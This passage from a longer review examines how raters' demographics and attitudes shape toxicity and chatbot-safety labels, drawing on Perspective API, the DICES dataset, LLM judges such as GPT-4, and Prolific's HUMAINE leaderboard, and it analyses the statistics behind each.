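Sap and colleagues also asked whose ratings an automatic toxicity detector matched. They chose Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. It launched in 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including many that used its scores to filter training data or grade language models. Jigsaw trained the system on human labels but did not document the raters' demographics. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

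The comparison used the posts and raters of the second study. Sap and colleagues obtained Perspective's score for each post. They split the raters into those above and those below the average on each attitude, and similarly by politics, gender and race. Within each group, they computed the correlation between Perspective's scores and the raters' scores, separately for each kind of post. They then used the standard Fisher transformation to test whether the two groups' correlations differed by more than chance.

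On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). On African American English, the scores tracked the racism ratings of some groups more closely than others:

| Perspective tracked more closely | Than | Difference in correlation | p |
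|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| Raters high in language purism | Raters low in it | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Raters high in traditionalism | Raters low in it | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| White raters | Black raters | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and its results should be read cautiously. Of their 80 such comparisons, 13 had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, so there is probably some real pattern, but the comparisons share raters and posts, so they are far from independent. None of the ten comparisons of offensiveness ratings for anti-Black posts showed a difference.

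A correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. The correlations alone therefore cannot establish Sap and colleagues' conclusion that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts as raters with racist beliefs do. If raters low in racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post the top score, their ratings would vary little and would correlate weakly with almost anything. Comparing average scores or whole distributions would test the conclusion better.

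Nobody can repeat the comparison on the same system. Sap and colleagues collected their scores in October 2021, and Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which rescoring one set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A change of that size could also alter which raters the system matched. Without records of who the original raters were, researchers who measured such biases could not trace them to the people who supplied the labels.

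### How much identity explains once the rater is known

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against inferring one person's ratings from a group average, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much demographics help when a model has to predict individual ratings. They assembled 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. (Occhipinti and colleagues later used part of this collection.)

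Researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an ID number for the rater, which is uninformative by itself but lets the model learn that person's habits from their other ratings in the training data.

When the model predicted how raters from its training data would rate new texts, including their demographics helped a little and including their IDs helped much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. For raters absent from the training data, neither demographics nor IDs gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate, demographics should have helped with new raters too.

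Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small gain to raters with rare demographic profiles. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high school education or less, so his profile alone identifies him. The improvement was large for raters with unique profiles like his, but there was no consistent gain for raters with common profiles.

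The study covers American raters and only four characteristics, none of them political or moral, so it does not test the attitudes that mattered most in Sap and colleagues' study. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study with the opposite result, in which adding demographics improved predictions and adding rater IDs made them worse than using the text alone.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to measure how much of the variance in ratings, meaning their spread around the average, "persona variables" could explain. These variables included demographics and, where available, attitudes and behaviour. They explained less than 10% of the variance in nine of ten datasets, and 10.6% in the tenth, a large collection of toxicity ratings. By comparison, similar variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president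 in 2012.

In the data from Sap and colleagues' second study, persona variables explained only 4.5% of the variance in ratings, even though they included attitudes. Differences between posts explained another 57%. Persona variables therefore explained about a tenth of the variance that remained among people rating the same post.

This is much less than the 33% associated with racist beliefs in the first study, partly because the two figures measure different things. The 33% describes each person's average over five similar posts, which smooths out reactions to single posts. Hu and Collier's regression predicts individual ratings and gives each persona variable the same effect on every post. If a belief lowers ratings of anti-Black posts and raises ratings of African American English, the two effects partly cancel, and the estimated effect is small. The shorter attitude questions in the second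 study probably also added noise.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language with a model that gives each rater their own baseline for strictness, so a characteristic such as age counts only if it explains more than ordinary differences between individuals. In two datasets, no characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In the other, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In an international dataset, by contrast, the value raters placed on protecting the vulnerable predicted their ratings by itself.

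The choice of method can also change the answer on the same data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal, especially for age, in the toxicity collection where Hu and Collier found their highest share. When Maurer and colleagues analysed three samples of that collection, the only characteristics with a clear effect in all three were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. These are almost second ratings of the same comment, so they should predict its toxicity label. Maurer and colleagues describe their method as conservative, and it may have missed weaker effects of age or politics.

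### Why a small share of variance can matter

A characteristic that says little about one person can still shift the average of a group. If a group makes up a share p of the raters, and its average differs from everyone else's by g standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a rating from the average), then group membership explains

R² = p(1 − p) × g²

of the variance. For a group that makes up half the pool, an R² of 5% means a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. If raters call a post toxic whenever their reaction passes a cutoff midway between the two averages, and reactions follow a bell curve, about 59% of one group and 41% of the other will apply the label. Adding more raters would not close this gap.

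The formula also shows why a narrow pool of raters can hide a difference between groups. If a group makes up only 10% of the raters, the same R² of 5% means a gap of 0.75 standard deviations. Black and white raters differed by 0.30 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point, on the anti-Black posts, but race explained only about 1% of the variance because only 13% of the raters were Black.

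A developer who wants to predict one person's ratings should therefore collect some of that person's past labels. To find out whether a judge's reference labels lean towards one group, the developer needs group averages, calculated separately for different kinds of text. Suppose a judge learned from raters who were too lenient on anti-Black posts and too harsh on African American English. Its average toxicity score over a mixture of the two could look reasonable even though its scores for both were wrong.

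## DICES: one set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by different groups

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Google researchers released in 2023, is one of the few datasets with enough raters to compare group averages in this way. Its larger set has 990 conversations, but most of the research on group differences uses the smaller set of 350, because every rater judged every conversation in it.

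### Design of the dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into unsafe answers. Each conversation has at most five turns. In the smaller set, DICES-350, about 22% of the conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender. In-house experts considered more than 40% of them benign.

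For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues wanted 120 raters in the United States, ten for each combination of three age groups (Gen Z, millennial, Gen X or older) and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latinx, white). They recruited 123, including 16 multiracial people, but the ages were uneven, with 56 raters from Gen Z and 31 from Gen X or older. All 123 raters judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the reply unsafe in that rater's overall rating. They later removed 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 raters' overall ratings were 33% "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and the rest "unsure".

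DICES-990 had 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, who answered 24 safety questions. Each rater rated only some of the conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. The set suits comparisons between the two countries but is less suited to comparing small groups, since two raters may differ partly because they saw different conversations.

### Why each conversation needs so many raters

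Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per item. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared small numbers of raters with a larger pool. They kept 112 of the DICES-350 raters and computed the share who called each reply unsafe. Individual raters' answers had a median correlation of 0.51 with this share, and the average of three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.72. When they split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95.

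These numbers fit a standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula. If two raters' answers correlate at ρ, the average of n raters correlates with the average of a very large pool at

r(n) = √( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

The 0.95 between halves of 56 raters implies that ρ is about 0.25, which gives:

| Raters averaged | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation with a very large pool | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

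Five raters are therefore tolerable for estimating what the pool as a whole thinks. But if each comes from a different group, every group has only one rater, which is too few to estimate well what that group thinks.

Even 25 raters per group leave a lot of uncertainty about a single conversation. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user gets back. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 white raters. The standard error of that 34-point gap is about 14 points, so chance would produce a gap as large in roughly one comparison in 80, or up to four times across 350 conversations. The history of lynching makes a real difference very plausible, but this conversation is weak evidence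 by itself because it was picked as an illustration.

Pooling the conversations averages out slips in individual ratings but not differences between raters, because someone who is strict about one conversation tends to be strict about the next. If 25 raters each judge 350 conversations, a test that treated their 8,750 ratings as independent would find group differences too often, because the ratings come from only 25 people.

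Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, avoid this with a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave each person's ratings intact, and recompute each measure. After many shuffles, they count how often a random group gave a result as extreme as the real one. Their main measure divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A value of 1 means group membership makes no difference, and a higher value means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

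### Which groups differed

White raters gave the fewest "unsafe" ratings on average, and white men were especially likely to call a conversation safe, according to Movva and colleagues' summary of Prabhakaran and colleagues' results. Men and women as a whole disagreed on few conversations.

Groups also differed in how much their own members agreed, but the ranking depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose their group's most popular answer, while Latinx raters agreed most on Krippendorff's alpha. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which kept all 123 raters, found an alpha of only 0.14 among white raters, the lowest of any group. This is probably because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which lowers the score most when one answer dominates, and white raters chose "safe" more often. No group was close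 to unanimous, with alphas ranging from 0.14 to 0.25, against 0.20 for the whole pool.

Homan and colleagues pooled both DICES sets, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and fitted a model that gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline. With other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. A study that recorded these raters only as "Asian" or only as "women" would have averaged the two groups together and might have found no effect.

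Severity affected some groups' ratings more than others'. As conversations went from benign to extreme on the experts' scale, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose by 33 percentage points for Indigenous women (from 20% to 53%) but by only 11 points for white women. South Asian and Latinx raters showed weaker signs of the same sensitivity.

Some of these findings rest on very few people, as only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference. They also contradict themselves on age, a strong predictor in their model. They write in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in the discussion that younger raters were more likely to choose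 "unsafe". Adding the combinations to the model raised the variance explained by its predictors only slightly, from 28.1% to 29.7%.

Homan and colleagues analysed only the overall rating, as Aroyo and colleagues mostly did. Their results show that some groups react more strongly to severe content, but not whether groups disagree more about, for example, bias than misinformation. The 16 separate answers would allow that comparison, but splitting the data further leaves fewer "unsafe" ratings to compare.

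### Experts against the crowd

Each conversation in DICES-350 also has a "gold" label, which a trust-and-safety specialist assigned and a pool of five experts then checked. The gold label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened in 4%.

Majority voting probably accounts for part of this. When a user complained about people dwelling on the Holocaust and the chatbot asked what the Holocaust was, 45.5% of Movva and colleagues' raters called the reply unsafe, so a majority rule counts it as safe. A judge's validation results depend heavily on which labels it is checked against. A judge that matched the majority perfectly would label as safe about 105 replies that the experts considered unsafe, and one that matched the experts perfectly would agree with the majority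 only 66% of the time.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a study of the same 350 conversations, links these disagreements to the structure and content of the dialogue and to the reasons people gave for their ratings. It argues against treating the experts' labels as the truth and the crowd's as error. The experts write the guidelines, so they know best what a company's policy forbids, but they don't necessarily represent the people who will use the chatbot.

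Some disagreement may come from the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses each DICES rater's labels to model the rules they appear to follow, and finds that some judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the last reply. Raters also objected to follow-up questions from the chatbot, especially ones that encouraged further discussion of a controversial subject. Misreading the task reveals little about what people believe is safe, and hiring more raters does not cancel it out. If one group misread the task more often than another, the result would look like a difference in values.

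### Quality filters and sincere minorities

Homan and colleagues report that, to decide which raters to remove, the team flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer again and again, or worked unusually fast or slowly, and inspected each case by hand. Speed is fairly safe evidence of carelessness because it does not depend on what the rater thinks. Flagging people for disagreement is riskier because it can catch sincere people with rare views, as Chatbot Arena's check on its voters can. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from noise.

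The published counts show who left:

| Group | Recruited | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| Latinx | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |

The filter did not single out one racial minority, although it removed no Latinx raters. It removed men almost three times as often as women, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in forty. The men may have been less careful. But the counts don't rule out that many of them sincerely thought almost everything was safe, in which case removing them would make men and women look more alike than they are.

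Movva and colleagues removed only 11raters, chosen for extreme disagreement with the majority. Several of them had rated nearly every conversation safe or nearly every one unsafe. Omar and colleagues removed nobody. The public dataset includes the flagged raters, so anyone who reports a group difference can, and probably should, check whether it holds both with and without them.

### GPT-4 against the average rater and each group

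Movva and colleagues had five language models rate the same conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They chose the prompt's wording using DICES-990, so DICES-350 remained a fair test. The human raters had answered yes or no, so to compare GPT-4 with them, Movva and colleagues counted a GPT-4 score of 3 or more as "unsafe".

GPT-4's yes-or-no ratings correlated with the pool average at 0.59, better than 81% of individual raters and well above the median of 0.51. With the full five-point scores, the correlation was 0.61. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, did nearly as well. GPT-4 reached 0.59 when the prompt had it write a one-sentence analysis first. When it gave a rating alone, it reached only 0.47, below the median rater. Beating the median rater is also not very hard, because single raters are so noisy. By the formula above, GPT-4's ratings were worth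 about one and a half raters, and a panel of three people beat it easily.

GPT-4 judged 27 replies safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. In one conversation, a user admitted to an affair and the chatbot recommended honest communication. GPT-4 called the reply completely safe, but 76.8% of raters called it unsafe. Movva and colleagues interpret such cases as a difference in values, with the raters less willing to let chatbots give advice. But if raters were judging the whole exchange, some may have been reacting to the affair instead.

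GPT-4 also objected to 21 replies that most raters accepted. Fifteen of them involved stereotypes, including flattering ones, or a chatbot that failed to challenge a user's bigotry. GPT-4 was stricter than the majority about prejudice and more lenient about advice, which a single correlation doesn't show.

To see whether GPT-4 matched some people better than others, the team divided the raters into ten groups by race and gender and correlated GPT-4's scores with each group's average. They used a permutation test like the one in GRASP, with 5,000 shuffles. Every group's correlation fell within the range that covered 99% of random groups of the same size.

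This is weak evidence that GPT-4 treated the groups alike, as Movva and colleagues stress, because the ten groups had only about 11 raters each. For Latinx women, the range for random groups ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4's correlation with them could have been almost 0.10 lower than with a typical group of that size and still fallen within the range. The middle of that range is below GPT-4's overall 0.61 because averages of 11 people are noisy. By the same formula, a judge that correlates at 0.61 with the whole pool should correlate at only about 0.55 with 11 raters picked at random. Judges will therefore tend to appear to favour larger groups over smaller ones unless researchers correct for group size.

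The range narrows roughly with the square root of the group's size, so halving it would take about four times as many raters, or some 450 people who each judged all 350 conversations. The dataset was large enough to show that groups rate safety differently, but the question about the judge is harder to answer because it depends on how one set of differences corresponds to another. More conversations would reduce some of the noise but wouldn't make up for the small number of people in each group.

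Raters within the same group also varied widely in how well GPT-4 matched them. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all 112 raters. Within groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men, so knowing a rater's race and gender often did not narrow down how well GPT-4 would match them.

Finally, the team asked GPT-4 to predict which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing white raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the measured differences. This is again partly because the groups were small, which made the measured differences noisy.

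Studies of offensive language have reported that AI judges' ratings match those of some groups of raters better than others, but *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that these gaps can reverse from one dataset to the next.

### Newer judges on the same conversations

The models that Movva and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In 2026, Omar and colleagues used DICES-350 to test whether newer models could replace one of the human raters. For each conversation, they drew three human ratings, replaced one with the judge's, and measured how much alpha fell. The judge passes if they can be confident that the fall is no more than 10% of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. Alpha for the whole pool is 0.20, so the largest allowed fall is 0.08.

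Each of the 11 judges used its best prompt, and four passed the test on the whole pool of raters: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its small open model Gemma 3 12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three failed with Latinx raters, and Luna failed in two more groups, all by small margins.

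The three judges' failures with Latinx raters may partly reflect the test's design and chance, so they don't establish that the judges match this group less well. Latinx raters agreed with each other more than any other group did (alpha 0.25), so an outsider's rating disrupts their agreement more, and the allowance is slightly smaller. A judge that was equally mediocre for everyone would tend to fail with this group first. This can't fully explain the failures, since Gemini and Terra passed with Black raters, whose alpha was 0.24. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 22 Latinx raters, and a judge that must satisfy more groups is more likely to fail with one by bad luck. The three failures also aren't independent findings, because language models often make the same mistakes.

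Omar and colleagues found a more general pattern by simulating a pool of raters with one large group and one small one. A judge that followed the large group usually passed when tested against the whole pool, even if it ignored the small group. But a judge that faithfully followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) sorted the DICES prompts into 14 kinds of risk, had a language model write more for the rare kinds, and attached a demographic profile to each prompt. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, then rated how safe each prompt was "under the given demographic context". GPT-4o scored 0.87 for reliability and only 0.119 for demographic sensitivity, and Naseem and colleagues conclude that such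 evaluation can be "demographically robust".

That conclusion is weak evidence that the judge reflects different groups. The human groups in DICES disagreed, so a judge whose scores hardly change with the profile may be missing differences it should reproduce. The original ratings cannot show whether it is, because DICES raters judged the chatbot's replies and these judges saw only prompts. The benchmark may also contain far fewer distinct prompts than its 43,050 entries suggest, because that total equals the number of rater and conversation pairs in DICES-350, which come from just 350 conversations.

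## HUMAINE: language models ranked by age, ethnicity and party

HUMAINE, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the votes of paid participants, has far more people in each group than DICES. Its participants choose which of two models they prefer, while DICES raters judge whether a reply is safe. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe its method and results in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells human evaluation to AI developers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that balanced, paid samples are better than Chatbot Arena's self-selected voters. It has released the votes, so others can check the results.

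### Recruitment and voting

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to fill 22 demographic groups, or strata, and paid them £9 an hour. Six strata were age groups (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or older in each country), eight were ethnic groups (four in each country), and eight were political (Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US, and supporters of five parties in the UK). One person could belong to three strata, such as young, Hispanic and Democrat.

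Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, out of 28 in the study. After at least three turns (the median was six), they picked the better model or declared a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and which model was better overall. The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities, many of which the team merged because their ratings were correlated.

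Participants gave 119,890 answers, or about 24,000 sets of five, so most people judged only one pair of models. Unlike in DICES-350, only one person judged each conversation, so the votes, like Arena's, provide no human baseline for an AI judge.

HUMAINE's quality filter is less likely than the one in DICES to remove sincere people with rare views, because it was based on what people typed rather than how they voted. A small OpenAI model flagged one-word messages, copied text and other signs of low effort. Participants who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the total, had to leave.

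### A Bradley-Terry model with group adjustments

HUMAINE ranks models with a version of the Bradley-Terry model rather than a simple win rate, which would be misleading because some models faced stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the winner from the difference between two competitors' skill scores, as the formula for reward models does. Petrova and colleagues extend it to account for ties and group differences, and fit separate scores for each of the five questions.

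Each model has a global skill, θ. It also has a small adjustment for every age group, ethnic group and political group, which is positive if that group likes the model more than other groups do. For a particular rater, the three relevant adjustments add up to u. The advantage of model A over model B is then

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of the three possible votes are

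P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

with Z = e^η + e^−η + ν. The number ν sets how common ties are. When two models are equally good, a ν of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time and a ν of 3.7 gives them 65% of the time.

Suppose A leads B by 0.2 in global skill, and young raters' adjustments favour A by a further 0.35. (These numbers are invented, and the adjustment is large.) Then η = 0.2 + 0.35/√3 ≈ 0.40. With ν at 0.22, a young rater picks A 63% of the time and B 28% of the time. If older raters' adjustments favour B by 0.35, η is almost zero, and an older rater picks each model 45% of the time.

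With so many groups and language models, some adjustments would look large by chance. The statistical model reduces this risk through partial pooling. It estimates how much preferences vary in general by age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups mostly agree, it shrinks all the age adjustments towards zero.

Because the model adds its adjustments together, it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing tie rates in combined groups with the rates that addition would predict. The largest deviation was 2.0 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, but the smallest British group, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations, so few that chance could produce a gap that large. The test covered only how often people declared ties, not which model they preferred, so combinations of characteristics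 may still matter for preferences, as Homan and colleagues found they did for safety ratings.

### Reweighting votes to match the census

The leaderboard is meant to show what the public prefers, so the last step is post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the census population. In an invented example, 60% of young adults prefer model A to model B, compared with 50% of the middle group and 40% of the oldest.

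| Age group | Prefer model A | Share of an online pool | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 55 or older | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| Weighted result | | 56% | 49.3% |

The share of the pool that prefers A is 0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% = 56%. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population, which are close to those of American adults, gives 0.30 × 60% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.37 × 40% = 49.3%, so B wins narrowly. An AI judge that preferred B would look wrong when checked against the pool, even though it matched the population's preference.

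HUMAINE does the same with skill scores instead of percentages. It takes each model's global skill and adds its average adjustment for age, ethnicity and politics, weighted by census shares. It then uses these adjusted skills to compute how many points each model would win if it played every other model once, with half a point for a tie.

### Age mattered most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank and averaged the differences:

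| Groups compared by | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked 1st among Americans under 35 but 5th among those over 54. In the UK, it fell from 2nd in the younger group to 10th in the older one. Gemini ranked higher among older people than younger ones, and came first in the older groups in both countries.

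These shifts are partly noise. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only 130 to 190 per model. Bhatia (2026) warns in the Prolific article *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that even 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not to fix its exact rank. Partial pooling reduces the noise by using data from other groups, but Magistral was also in a cluster of models whose overall scores were hard to tell apart, so a small change in votes could move it several places. Petrova and colleagues do not report how far ranks would shift between randomly formed groups, which a permutation test like the one in GRASP would show.

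Chance affects the shifts by age, ethnicity and politics, so comparing them is safer than relying on the size of any one. The shift by age is clearly larger than the other two, but the order of politics and ethnicity is less certain. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier account covering 27 models, described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of the order in the later paper. It also reported that demographic differences were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the rankings.

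The small effect of politics is consistent with Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs strongly predict what people call racist. Their raters judged posts chosen to be contentious, whereas HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking. Democrats and Republicans have little reason to disagree about the answers to most of these questions.

A model's rank could change as much with the question raters were asked as with their age. Magistral ranked 2nd for the flow of conversation, 7th for task performance and 12th for trust and safety. xAI's Grok 3 ranked 2nd for task performance but 8th for communication style. An AI judge told to reward correct reasoning might therefore disagree with raters of any age who voted for the more pleasant conversation.

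### Who declares a tie

On the overall question, 9.7% of votes by people aged 18 to 34 were ties, compared with 12.5% among those aged 55 or older. On task performance, ties rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness, perhaps because they expect different things from AI. The pairings may also have contributed, because the algorithm that matched models within each stratum favoured contests with uncertain outcomes, so some groups may have seen more evenly matched pairs.

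Because older raters declare more ties, a judge that never declares one will agree with them slightly less often, even if it shares their favourites. Excluding ties removes this effect but discards a larger share of older raters' votes than of younger raters'.

The problem is much larger for trust and safety, where 65% of votes were ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would agree with 65% of these votes but have a kappa of zero. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may give people too little evidence to judge safety. DICES avoided the second problem by using deliberately provocative conversations. Most HUMAINE conversations probably never raised safety issues, so its trust votes are a poor basis for deciding whether groups differ over safety.

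### Opposite preferences on the same pair of models

A change in rank does not show which pairs of models two groups disagree about. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for such pairs in a later release of the HUMAINE votes. For each pair and each group, they computed the margin

M = (votes for A − votes for B) / (votes for A + votes for B)

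A positive margin means that the group prefers A, so two groups hold opposite preferences when one has a positive margin and the other a negative one. Khalaf and colleagues estimated how often two different groups drawn at random disagree in this way, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. Among 15 HUMAINE models, they found some pairs of models on which ethnic groups held opposite preferences and some on which political groups did.

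Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the 2,826 votes from political independents average about 27 per pair. Two groups of 27 voters, each drawn from a population in which 60% prefer the same model, would show opposite majorities about a quarter of the time. Small samples also affect the paper's most striking examples, which come from Chatbot Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt. Votes on English prompts favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while votes on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favoured Gemini, but the pair had only 54 votes on English prompts, 17 on Polish, 10 on Russian and 5 on Chinese.

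Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested their method on votes they had held back. Their paper is mainly about replacing a single ranking with a lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among several models. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no single model beats the mixture on average. Their "robust" version also protects the group that the mixture serves worst. They calculated lotteries from 80% of the HUMAINE votes and tested them on the other 20%. The robust version raised the win rate in the worst-served ethnic group and modestly lowered it in the best-served groups.

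If every reversal were noise, protecting a particular group should bring little benefit on new votes. But part of the gain could come from mixing several strong models, which makes the result less likely to depend on flukes in the first 80%. Khalaf and colleagues did not group the HUMAINE voters by age, the characteristic for which Petrova and colleagues found the most disagreement.

### People outside the panel

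Post-stratification corrects the size of each group but assumes that the group's members in the panel resemble those outside it. In the invented example, suppose that half of people aged 55 or older would never join an online panel, and that 30% of this half prefer model A, compared with 40% of the half who would join. Support for A in the population is then about 47%, not 49.3%, and reweighting the panel's votes by age would not reveal the difference.

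*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives some idea of how large such differences can be. In late 2024, the team behind a long-running survey of American attitudes to AI put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option and 1,099 people from Ipsos and similar panels. The panels also used quotas for education and income.

| | Prolific | Ipsos and similar |
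|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Had no experience with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |

After census weighting, the samples still differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. Demographics and experience with AI explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI. For several other attitudes, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction, so adjusting for them would have widened the actual one.

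The survey measured attitudes to AI rather than preferences between chatbot answers, and the second sample did not perfectly represent the public either. But experience with chatbots could plausibly affect what people want from one, and HUMAINE does not weight for it. It also does not weight for education or gender, two of the characteristics Petrova and colleagues would like to add. If older people on Prolific are unusually comfortable with technology, HUMAINE may understate the difference between age groups.

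The sample also covers only two countries, both wealthy and English-speaking. According to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the pool now includes some participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, but the 22 groups are still American and British.

### Different tastes or different questions

Because participants chose their own topics, differences between groups may come from what they asked about. Suppose that people of every age prefer model A 65% of the time on creative tasks and 45% of the time on health questions. If 70% of young people's conversations are creative and 30% are about health, they will prefer A 59% of the time. If older people have the opposite mix, they will prefer A 51% of the time. The groups will differ by 8 points even though their tastes are identical.

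Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the conversations by topic and type of task. It classified 71.5% as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. They say internal tests supported using GPT-4.1 for this but give no figures for its agreement with people. They do not break the topics down by age, and in its 2025 account Prolific left the interaction between topics and demographics to future work.

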